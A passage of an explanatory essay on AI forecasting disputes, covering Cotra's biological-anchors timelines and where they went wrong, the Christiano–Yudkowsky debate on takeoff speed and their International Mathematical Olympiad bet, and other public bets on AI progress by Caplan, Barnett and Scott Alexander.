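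Humbali also argues, in a way that resembles Gregory Lewis's case for modesty, that someone who expects AI early and admits they could be wrong should move towards 2050, because Cotra's wider distribution expresses less confidence. Yudkowsky replied that a distribution with its median 50,000 years away would be wider still, yet it would imply about 99% confidence that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years. So uncertainty alone is no reason to choose a later date. The same objection applies to the forecasters Kokotajlo had criticised for moving their dates back to correct a suspected bias.

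### Cotra's side

Karnofsky's main complaint was that Yudkowsky had attacked assumptions Cotra did not make. She had written that AI might come from a completely different method, and reasoned that by the time developers could afford one workable route, somebody would probably have taken it or a cheaper one. On that reading, her date is a soft upper limit, as Karnofsky had argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Some of her advisers also thought her probabilities were too low, but she treated them as a central estimate because a shortage of data, the need for testing, or regulation might delay AI even after the computation became affordable.

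Yudkowsky had anticipated this too. An upper limit holds only if the route works at all, and he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. That guess was wrong. Developers kept improving large networks trained by the same basic method, gradient descent, which adjusts parameters step by step, and by 2026 their models were far more capable than GPT-4.

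Alexander reviewed the dispute in February 2022 without fully taking either side. He illustrated Yudkowsky's case with a Victorian scientist who sees that the Moon travels through space and concludes that people will have spaceships once they can build ships as big as the Moon. If ships keep doubling in length every 18 years, that will happen in 2052. Alexander was also uneasy that the estimates of the computation needed for training spanned 17 orders of magnitude, yet four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050.

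Two arguments persuaded Alexander to take Cotra's report somewhat seriously. Christiano had compared evolved things with their engineered equivalents and found that nature's versions were usually better by no more than a few orders of magnitude. Carl Shulman argued that computing power had grown much faster than the number of researchers and explained more of AI's progress, partly because people develop new methods once they have the hardware to try them. Still, Alexander wrote only that "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it". He found Yudkowsky's forecast even less useful, because it contained no dates and in effect amounted to "early", with no reasoning he could inspect.

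Alexander also changed several of the model's inputs, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. The model looked less sensitive to its inputs than it was because the changes partly cancelled out. He had assumed faster progress in algorithms, but slower progress in hardware and slower growth in spending and the economy.

Cotra soon moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative, thought short horizons might be enough for training, and found that AI had progressed surprisingly fast.

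### What went wrong with the forecast

Alexander returned to the subject in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), drawing on a review by John Crox that compared Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Cotra had expected effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold a year. She was close on spending and on the price of computing, but did not account for developers running each training job for longer. Her largest error was in algorithms, which she expected to become 30% more efficient each year. They became 200% more efficient each year, a threefold improvement.

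Alexander described the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant annual growth factor *g*, covering that distance takes 12/log₁₀(*g*) years. The forecast growth factor was 3.6 for computing power and algorithms combined. Dividing it by the 1.3 for algorithms leaves 2.8 for raw computing power. The measured factor for raw computing power alone is also 3.6. Correcting one input at a time shows how much each error mattered.

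| Growth in effective compute | Factor per year | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| With measured computing power only | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| With measured algorithms only | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| As measured | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Counting from 2020, the forecast rate leads to about 2042 and the measured rate to about 2032. The 2042 date is ten years earlier than Cotra's median, partly because she expected growth to slow as spending approached its limit. Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's more detailed 2023 model, which also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, and got 2030. Davidson's original inputs had given 2043.

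Cotra had said that algorithms were the part of the model she had studied least. She relied mostly on one paper, by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to recognise images as well as AlexNet, a network from 2012. The requirement had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not work directly towards a goal that no one had reached. Later research contradicted this, finding that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is still a lot to gain, than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. This fits Christiano's chess comparison, in which software mattered most for levels of play that older programs could not reach.

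A 16-month halving time means progress of 68% a year. Using that rate without her adjustment would have cut the 21.6 years only to about 18, so the adjustment was not the main problem. Her limits on total progress were also far too tight. She allowed the medium-horizon anchor a thousandfold saving over the whole century, which algorithms would reach in a little over six years at the measured rate.

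Some people had noticed the weak point early. The blogger Nostalgebraist, who thought the whole model depended on Moore's Law continuing, remarked in passing that the algorithm forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. In 2022 a reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* asked Cotra why she still assumed a doubling time of two and a half years when newer data suggested one year. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety group Apollo Research, objected that she had used single values for such inputs. A range for each would have made the forecast less confident and shown which inputs mattered most.

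Alexander concluded that Cotra had been right about nearly everything except the date. As she expected, progress had been smooth and measurable, and had come largely from giant data centres. But he judged her date against what forecasters believed in 2026, when dates around 2030 were common, rather than against the actual arrival of AGI. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2025 post pointed out that Cotra's definition of transformative AI required a huge acceleration of the economy, and thought 2050 was still a reasonable median for that. Cotra had also given transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, so its arrival by then would not prove her probabilities wrong.

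### Whether a new method arrived

Alexander gave Yudkowsky partial credit. Yudkowsky had said in effect that AI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because someone invented something better. Alexander thought the first now looked likely and saw no sign of the second. In 2024, companies introduced models that work through a problem at length before answering. Alexander accepted that these models had increased the length of the tasks AI could complete, but thought the change too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

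One LessWrong user disagreed in a reply, arguing that letting models compute for longer when they answer was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had meant, since it allowed AI to improve quickly even though training computation grew much less for GPT-5 than for earlier generations. A reader countered that computing for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so the gain was worth perhaps two years of progress and could not be repeated indefinitely.

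Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that even a small advance within deep learning would upset Cotra's calculation if it reduced the computation needed for training much faster than by half every two years. His example was a better version of mixture-of-experts, which divides a network into parts that can work separately. He did not expect that technique to succeed, but many leading models now use it. Epoch found that better algorithms halved the computation needed about every seven and a half months, so by that standard his objection was right. His bolder claim, that AGI would come from a method that uses computation in a quite different way, has no support so far.

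The LessWrong reply also attacked averaging doubtful estimates. Rough guesses can work well when each is nearly right. If five independent inputs are each off by a factor of two, their product is typically off by a factor of 2^√5, or less than five. But averaging can't help if the process behind the estimates is broken. The writer imagined an economist who gives a 10% chance to the second coming of Christ and 10% to the arrival of aliens with advanced technology. These cancel out in the average, but they are good reasons to doubt the other 80%. The writer saw counting the computation of nematodes as a similar warning sign. Alexander had found that the median hardly changed if he kept only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days. The nematodes therefore did not cause the error, though a reader could still fairly trust the report less because of them.

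A commenter on Alexander's article suspected that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's answer in advance, and that she would have adjusted something else if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress. Alexander had considered this and come to doubt it, because hardly any other research on algorithmic progress existed in 2020, and even a generous reading of it would have given too late a date. The commenter replied that Cotra's 2022 update had shortened her forecast without simply raising that input, so she must have had other inputs she could adjust. Their disagreement can't be settled from the numbers alone.

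### Open Philanthropy's past beliefs

Two months before Alexander's article, Yudkowsky wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy had held badly mistaken views, estimating a median of about thirty years to AGI and a chance of ruin below 10%. He said it had let these views control its funding and had promoted them over better ones. He asked people who knew the organisation to prove him wrong.

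A researcher whose group Open Philanthropy had funded agreed that thirty years and about 10% were a fair summary of its beliefs around 2020. But the researcher said these numbers made little difference to technical grants, because people preferred to fund work that would help if AI came soon, a case in which they thought they had more influence. Another commenter pointed out that in 2016 Karnofsky had put the chance of AGI within twenty years above 10% and cited this as a reason to make AI a priority. Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who, while others are trying to fill the lifeboats, tells everyone that the ship has a 10% chance of going down within the week.

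Karnofsky wrote that he now thought transformative AI more likely than not by about 2031, and accepted that his old forecast might have been bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he knew of very few people whose equally specific forecasts looked better, and named Kokotajlo as one. He also argued that bad forecasts need not lead to bad decisions. Many people who expected AI soonest had wanted him to put less effort into policy, which he thought would have been a mistake.

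Others asked whether Yudkowsky had done better than Cotra. One commenter inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 from a bet and a tweet of his, and estimated that he would beat Cotra only if AI able to replace humanity arrived before 2037. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" was better than saying a lot of wrong things. That is a fair defence of his 2021 essay, in which he declined to name a year, but it also means he can get little credit for accuracy beyond being right about the direction of Cotra's error.

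Kokotajlo's own forecast came from Cotra's model. He recalled changing each input in her spreadsheet to what he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky saw this as proof that the method was empty. He said that if people could get 2030 or 2050 from it equally well, they were starting with an intuition and then looking for numbers to match. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. Epoch's measurements have since left less room to choose the growth rates, and they support Kokotajlo's faster ones. How much computation AGI requires is still a guess, and Yudkowsky's original objection applies to it as much as it did in 2021.

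## Christiano, Yudkowsky and the bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

A few months before he criticized Cotra's report, mainly over when AGI would arrive, Yudkowsky argued with Paul Christiano about what its arrival would look like. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy for several years before anyone built a vastly superhuman system. Yudkowsky thought the world might look fairly ordinary until one system suddenly overwhelmed it. They debated by online chat in September 2021, with Cotra and others joining in, and the transcripts came out that November.

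Yudkowsky had argued much the same point with Hanson in 2008, but Christiano's views were closer to Yudkowsky's than Hanson's were. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI, expected deep learning to produce superhuman AI, and thought the result could be disastrous. He also wanted both of them to make predictions that would show within a few years whose view was better.

### A test for slow takeoff

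In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano had proposed that takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, compared with about 3% today. People in a slow takeoff would therefore live through several years of growth far faster than the world economy has ever had. In a fast takeoff, growth might go from 3% to 3,000% without a period at around 30% in between.

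The word "slow" is a little misleading, because Christiano thought a slow takeoff meant that AI would change the world sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this was true only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes possible, which people who expect a slow takeoff tend to put later. He also didn't recognise his own view in the description of a fast takeoff, because he expected economic growth to stay at about 5% until everyone died, without ever reaching 3,000% growth in a year.

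Christiano's main argument was that if a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed it, and would have made enormous profits in the meantime. He thought big jumps happened mostly in fields where few people worked and little money was at stake, because nobody had yet made the easy improvements. He expected trillions of dollars to have gone into AI by the time it became very powerful.

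Christiano reasoned the same way about AI that improves itself. At some point AI would double the speed of AI research. The next doubling might take another six months, and the one after that three. This would still be an intelligence explosion, but it would start at roughly the pace of human research and give some warning. If a system could improve itself out of control in a day, he argued, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and the earlier system would have set off the explosion.

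### Apes, atomic bombs and Go

Yudkowsky's main example of a jump was the step from ape to human. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the relevant brain machinery but much less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection shaped human ancestors to chip stone axes and outwit one another, but the resulting brain was general enough to design a nuclear reactor. He concluded that a fairly small change in design can take a mind past a threshold where it can master almost any subject, and that an AI could cross such a threshold even if the previous version had earned very little money.

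Christiano's essay answered that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution never selected them for it, whereas engineers will try to make every AI as useful as possible. If general intelligence is valuable, he argued, they will build a crude form of it early and improve it step by step. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano had explained why AI might not develop as human intelligence had, then treated smooth progress as the default without arguing for it.

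Christiano and Yudkowsky had each found a weakness in the other's case. The step from ape to human is a single example, produced by evolution, which selects for different things than AI developers do. It proves that such thresholds can exist, but not that AI developers are likely to cross one without realizing it. Christiano's reply weakens the best evidence for a jump but adds no evidence that progress will be smooth. That evidence had to come from the history of technology.

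Christiano and Yudkowsky compared AI to different technologies. Christiano thought AI would develop like computers, cars, solar panels and nearly everything else, and complained that Yudkowsky's only precedent was nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky added the Wright brothers, whose aeroplane did not depend on most of the money then being spent on transport. Christiano replied that aeroplanes needed years of improvement before they mattered much, and that even the atomic bomb came from a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He observed that each of them thought he was making the ordinary extrapolation and the other had picked a strange one. This was reference class tennis again, although both men now gave causal reasons for their choices.

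Christiano and Yudkowsky could at least measure one disputed case. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and Yudkowsky often cited it as a break in the trend. Christiano calculated the size of the break in Elo points, a rating scale based on who beats whom. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. AlphaGo's successor stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which was 16 years of progress at the earlier rate in about five years. Christiano allowed for extra hardware and flaws in the ratings, and his best guess was that DeepMind had reached that level ten years early, whereas he had expected about five before doing the calculation.

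Christiano still did not find this surprising, because hardly anyone had invested in Go before a large laboratory took it up. That explanation is reasonable, but a LessWrong reader pointed out that it depends on how broadly one defines the field. Computer Go was a nearly empty field in 2014, but it was also part of the crowded field of software. Start-ups also regularly beat large companies in well-funded industries. Before using Christiano's rule, a forecaster has to decide which field the next important AI system will belong to, which is another version of the reference class problem.

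### Why they found so little to bet on

Christiano said repeatedly that he would bet on almost anything, but Yudkowsky could not collect on his most distinctive prediction, the end of the world. They considered a bet on whether the economy would grow very fast before then, which Yudkowsky doubted. He could win that bet only once catastrophe was too close for such growth to happen first. Christiano suggested paying Yudkowsky if, for example, output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before, but admitted that paying out just before the end was unsatisfying.

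Bets about profits failed for another reason. Yudkowsky thought that regulation and slow adoption kept most clever inventions from having much economic effect. He said that scientists can design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it. He thought an AI might likewise come close to ending the world without having earned much, which ruled out the measure Christiano most wanted to use.

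They also differed in how much they claimed to know. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, would soon earn somewhere under $10 million a year and then double its revenue annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. This frustrated Christiano, because Yudkowsky still claimed that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had taken people like Christiano by surprise. Christiano suggested collecting events to which Yudkowsky gave a 20% chance and he gave 5%, but they never found five. If five such events had all failed to happen, that outcome would have been about 2.4 times as likely on Christiano's view as on Yudkowsky's (0.95^5 divided by 0.80^5).

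Christiano volunteered one prediction without an opponent, that competitors would erode Nvidia's large markup on AI chips. Instead, demand for the chips made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world. This is evidence against his general view, because one company stayed ahead for years even though the field was crowded and the reward for catching up was huge.

### 8% against 16%

The one clear disagreement they found concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for secondary-school students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems and write out full proofs. A gold medal usually requires complete solutions to five of the six problems, though in some years four are enough.

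In the comments under the transcripts, Christiano wrote that an AI gold medal was significantly more than five years away. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised to see one in 2024. He suspected that theorem-proving programs were missing one key idea, as Go programs had been before AlphaGo. A reader mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of gold by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky answered that his own estimate was at least 16%.

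Christiano had first given an AI a 1% chance of winning gold for 2024, then just under 4% for the end of 2025. He then looked through ten past contests, imagining how a very impressive theorem prover would do. He thought it would probably miss gold in four of them, would find gold difficult but possible in another four, and might well win it in the remaining two. He had forgotten how often solving four problems was enough for gold. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% and gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem of any contest from 2022 to 2025.

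Yudkowsky asked how far ahead Christiano could reliably rule out an AI achievement. He had once asked a gathering of AI experts to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. Only one answered, naming a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, which AI solved in the third year. Yudkowsky suspected that sceptics keep saying "not for ten years" until about two years before the event. Christiano replied that it depended on how long and steady a trend the forecaster had, and that theorem proving had received so little investment that there was hardly any trend to extend.

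In February 2022 OpenAI announced a program that had solved two past Olympiad problems, and Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, restated the predictions and said how he would score them. The winner would earn credit, not money, equal to the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that he and his opponent had given the actual outcome. He would earn one bit, for example, if he had given it twice the probability his opponent did.

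| Outcome | Christiano's probability | Yudkowsky's probability | Ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | 2 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| AI does not win gold | 92% | 84% | 1.095 | 0.13 bits to Christiano |

The scoring is lopsided because both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so neither would have been surprised by an outcome without one. Christiano would have needed nearly eight such outcomes to earn the credit that Yudkowsky could get from one gold medal. Christiano was uneasy about this and would have preferred a question on which his own probability was closer to 50% and Yudkowsky held the more unusual view.

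Christiano also wrote down in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. Combined with his 8% probability of a gold medal, the second change implies that he gave gold about a 13% chance if the world was heading for a fast takeoff and 6% if it was not.

But he warned that the result would be a poor test of their main disagreement. He said theorem proving had "~no trend to extrapolate", so the bet could not show whether extrapolating trends works. Few people had worked on the problem, so the bet also could not show whether crowded fields progress smoothly. He described it as mostly a test of his intuition about a subject he had never worked in. These warnings are hard to reconcile with such a large change in his probability of a fast takeoff, since the answer to a question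 that had little to do with continuity should have changed it less.

### Gold in July 2025

In 2024 a specialised Google system solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. Christiano had said beforehand that silver would not change his mind and would earn Yudkowsky no credit.

The forecasting site Manifold ran a play-money market on the bet, titled *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. It stood at 45% shortly before the 2025 contest. Christiano posted his terms there. The AI had to exist before 15 July, work within the human time limits and produce enough fully correct solutions for gold, with no partial credit. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. He was willing to let companies grade their own answers if the result looked defensible.

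The terms also addressed an earlier ambiguity about the deadline. Yudkowsky had spoken of AI having the ability by the end of 2025, while Christiano's 8% was for a system built before the contest. Christiano said he would have given about 10% if companies had until December to attempt the 2025 problems.

The difference did not matter. That month OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five problems, just enough for gold. The market jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. A reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* later noted that it had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". Another wrote that they had by then lost track of which theories the two men had been trying to test.

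### What the gold medals showed

Yudkowsky earned one bit under the agreed scoring. Someone who had trusted the two men equally and took the scoring literally would now give him two-thirds of the weight. Christiano had already withdrawn the suggestion that readers should do this, because neither man had thought about the question for more than a few hours. One commenter had proposed moving by about 5% instead. Both men had given fairly low probabilities to an event that then happened, and superforecasters in a tournament later in 2022 gave even lower ones.

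Christiano gave his own explanation just before the contest. He had competed in the Olympiad, and thought he had made the common mistake of overestimating how hard one's own field is for a machine. Yudkowsky had also been free to pick whichever of Christiano's numbers looked most wrong. Christiano pointed out that he had made his largest correction within a week, by looking at old problems, without any new evidence about AI. But he accepted that this was only part of the explanation, since AI had progressed in mathematics about as fast as it did in the top tenth of the outcomes he had imagined.

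Christiano was also wrong about the method. He had worried that a fairly traditional theorem prover would get lucky in a year with easy algebra and geometry, and he thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Google's 2024 system roughly fitted that expectation, but both winners in 2025 were language models that wrote ordinary proofs. They still failed on the hardest problem, which was in combinatorics, and Google's system had failed on both combinatorics problems the year before, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen.

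Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a different reason for caution, arguing that the choice of problems made the contest uninformative. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates Olympiad problems for difficulty. He rated the five that the models solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50, a level he calls "brutal". Only one other contest since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or lower. Google had already announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest, and in 2024 its specialised system had solved a problem rated 40. The models could hardly have shown a new level of ability in 2025, because the contest had no problems between those AI could already solve and those far beyond it.

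Epoch AI also examined the models' proofs. The first problem was easy for people, who could see that removing one line from a triangular pattern left a smaller copy of the same pattern. The models needed paragraphs of algebra to show this. In the other four proofs, they mostly followed the obvious route. Their reliability impressed the reviewer, since each model got a single submission and made no logical errors in five long proofs.

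This is a good argument that AI did not leap forward in July 2025, but it does little to defend Christiano's forecast. He made it in November 2021 and stood by it the following February, when OpenAI's program had solved only two past Olympiad problems. If models had nearly reached their July level by the spring of 2025, most of the surprising progress came before then. Christiano also knew that one easy contest might be enough, and his 8% was supposed to allow for that.

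AI won silver one year and gold the next, with partial successes in between, which looks more like Christiano's steady improvement than like a machine crossing a hidden threshold. The winning models also came from the busiest and best-funded part of the industry, so Christiano's warning that theorem proving was a neglected field applied less by 2025 than it had in 2022. Yudkowsky forecast the date better, but he reached his forecast by thinking the future hard to predict and doubling a number from Metaculus, so his success is only weak evidence for his theory of how minds cross thresholds. A mathematics contest could not test the jump they disputed, from useful AI to AI that nobody can control.

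### Takeoff in 2026

Cotra (February 2026) argued in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that the speed of takeoff had become the main source of disagreement about AI risk. Even people who were fairly relaxed about the danger often expected AGI within ten years, but she suspected that many of them thought AGI would take a very long time to change the physical world. Because "AGI" and "superintelligence" are vague terms, she preferred to ask about results. She asked how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields like batteries, robotics and spacecraft would make in each calendar year if AI in 2028 could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers.

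Christiano's own forecast became much more urgent that November. In a podcast interview published on 16 November, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He meant systems so much better than people at almost everything that people would have very little chance of controlling them. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, summarised this as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano by then headed the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes his forecast as one of several reactions to a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.

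Christiano put the risk of AI taking over within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Häggström (2026) notes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that Christiano stressed that the timing was very uncertain. Even so, in 2022 Christiano had put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at only 25%.

He also told Patel that there was "very little chance" of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth". He had just said that developers would probably have to slow the process down, and he was talking about how well society would cope. The remark was therefore not a retreat from his position in 2021, which concerned whether AI's abilities would rise continuously. He described the same mechanism he had set out for Yudkowsky, in which AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh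 Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought that apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

The economic side of his old view has held up less well. World output has continued to grow by roughly 3% a year, so to double over the four years to November 2027 it would have to grow by about 83% in the last year alone. If superintelligence arrives by then and soon doubles output within a year, takeoff will almost certainly have been fast by Christiano's own test. It could still count as slow if superintelligence took several years to have much effect on factories, mines and power stations, but then there would have been no economic warning before superintelligence arrived. In 2021 he had expected several years of warning.

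Yudkowsky never thought the speed of takeoff would make much difference to the outcome. He told Christiano in 2021 that AGI might come from a well-funded industry making small, steady improvements, and that he expected everyone to die in that case too. Christiano agreed that AI was dangerous whether takeoff was fast or slow. He thought a fast takeoff mainly made it more important to prepare in advance.

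## Other public bets on AI progress

The Olympiad bet was only for credit, but other forecasters have bet money on AI, mostly a few hundred dollars at a time. Some of them had already argued publicly for base rates or causal reasoning.

### Betting on the end of the world

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, often bets against predictions he finds far-fetched. He once challenged people who fear one particular catastrophe to explain why it worried them so much more than others did. In a reply that Caplan (2016) published, Yudkowsky listed claims about how AI works, starting with the claim that an intelligent machine can pursue almost any goal, and asked Caplan which of them he denied. So the two differed in method, but their January 2017 bet hardly tested that difference.

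Caplan bet Yudkowsky that AI outside human control would not end the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date. He paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, because Yudkowsky could not collect after the end of the world. If Caplan wins, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

Doubling the money looks like a 50% chance of doom, but Caplan also gives up the use of his $100 for 13 years. If he could have earned a real interest rate *r* elsewhere, and the world ends with probability *p*, the bet breaks even when

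200 × (1 − *p*) = 100 × (1 + *r*)^13.

With no interest, *p* is 50%. At 2% interest it is 35%, at 4% it is 17%, and at 5.5% it is zero. At 5.5%, Yudkowsky would therefore profit from taking the money even if he were sure the world would survive. Caplan called the bet "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan.

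Yudkowsky replied that he did not necessarily mean the bet as "a strong epistemic stance". In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan had won all his bets, so Yudkowsky half-jokingly tried to use Caplan's luck to save the world. The 35% is therefore a poor guide to what he believed. His AlphaGo bet is more informative. He had sided with superforecasters, and he later cited AlphaGo as having surprised people like Christiano.

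In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced the same wager with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. Doubling the money in less than four years amounts to a real interest rate of at least 19%. If Colbourn could borrow at 2%, he would gain only if the chance of doom were above about 46%. Caplan added that serious AI doomers should be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he had never met one who was. But even someone who puts the chance of doom at 40% thinks they will probably survive and still owe the money.

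### Barnett bets against AI, then on it

In April 2022 a LessWrong user wrote that there was a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and a fellow researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, thought this was strongly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven things would happen by a set date:

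- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.
- A developer trains one model with more than 10^30 FLOP, or with computing that would cost $1 billion to buy from cloud providers.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the hardest programming problems in a benchmark called APPS.
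- AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for the start of 2026, and three to one in their favour for the start of 2030. Tomás B. took the 2026 bet at $500 each. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, risking $1,500 to win $500.

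One commenter objected that the offer did not contradict the post, because the post's author had put the probability of dangerous AI at about 30%, while anyone taking the 2030 bet had to be more than 75% sure of reaching two milestones. Barnett answered that the milestones would be easy for anything close to AGI, and that he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI arrived before good self-driving cars and dishwashing robots. The post's author replied with a causal story in which AI becomes extremely good at writing software while its understanding of the physical world barely improves. Nobody bet on this difference in method.

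Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, years before either deadline. Barnett had already reviewed his mistakes. Scores on MMLU had been on track to exceed 90% within a few years. The computing power used for the largest models had been doubling every six months, and at that rate it would grow 128-fold in another three and a half years, easily passing his threshold. He had relied on others' claims that MATH was difficult, then downloaded the problems and found that many were routine. The dishwashing milestone was the only one he still defended. Simple trend extrapolation would have done better than his forecasts, which relied more on deference and guesswork than on any reference class.

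In two years, he had moved his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. He still did not conclude that AI was about to transform the world. He thought regulation or war might delay the effects of impressive software. That position is reasonable, but it means the milestones were a poor test of the claim he had offered to bet against.

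By January 2023 Barnett was betting on AI's progress, with Caplan taking the other side. ChatGPT had just got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm. Caplan bet $500 at even odds that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029, and Barnett paid his $500 in advance. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan wrote that he took base rates very seriously, and that new technologies had grossly overpromised and underdelivered at least 95% of the time.

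Caplan's argument used a reference class, but he did not list its members or say how he had counted them. The argument was also about whether technologies live up to their promoters' claims, and a technology that falls short of those claims can still pass an economics exam. One reader added that someone who always predicts failure will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters.

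Within three months, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, where 60 was enough for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year and a B in three years, and concluded, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He then gave GPT-4 a new exam to check that it had not already seen the answers. It scored 74 out of 90, with 50 needed for an A (Caplan 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). Caplan gave himself a 10 to 15% chance of winning the bet by luck and did not concede.

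### A fox wearing lipstick

Scott Alexander's bet began with a disagreement about how AI works. In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the things users asked for but often combined them wrongly. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of these errors, perhaps within months. A reader called Vitor thought the errors showed that the system lacked an internal model of the world, and that correcting them might be as hard as building human-level AI. He also reminded Alexander that an earlier forecast about the size of language models had been much too optimistic.

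They bet $100 at even odds on how well an AI could illustrate five prompts, such as an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. The best image generator available on 1 June 2025 would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail.

Alexander, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, declared victory that September with images from Google's Imagen. Readers objected, and professional evaluators at the data company Surge passed only one of the three pictures he had counted. In January 2024 Surge's founder gave a newer model two out of five. Forecasters had expected a more generous judgment, with the community forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) at 90%, but the question resolved to no. Late in 2024 a LessWrong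 user gave Imagen 3 four out of five in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, while Alexander thought it deserved three. The bet's terms were specific, but people still disagreed about whether images met them, including whether a llama had a bell on its tail.

OpenAI's GPT-4o settled the bet by getting all five right at the first attempt. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander (2025) reported that the agreed judge, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, had confirmed the win. Alexander also pointed to a reference class of his own, using examples from memory rather than a count. He said that whenever people had claimed AI could never do something without "real understanding", it had gone on to do it through better pattern-matching.

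The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the result but disputed the conclusion. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, he argued that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. GPT-4o failed four times to draw a new scene that included a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

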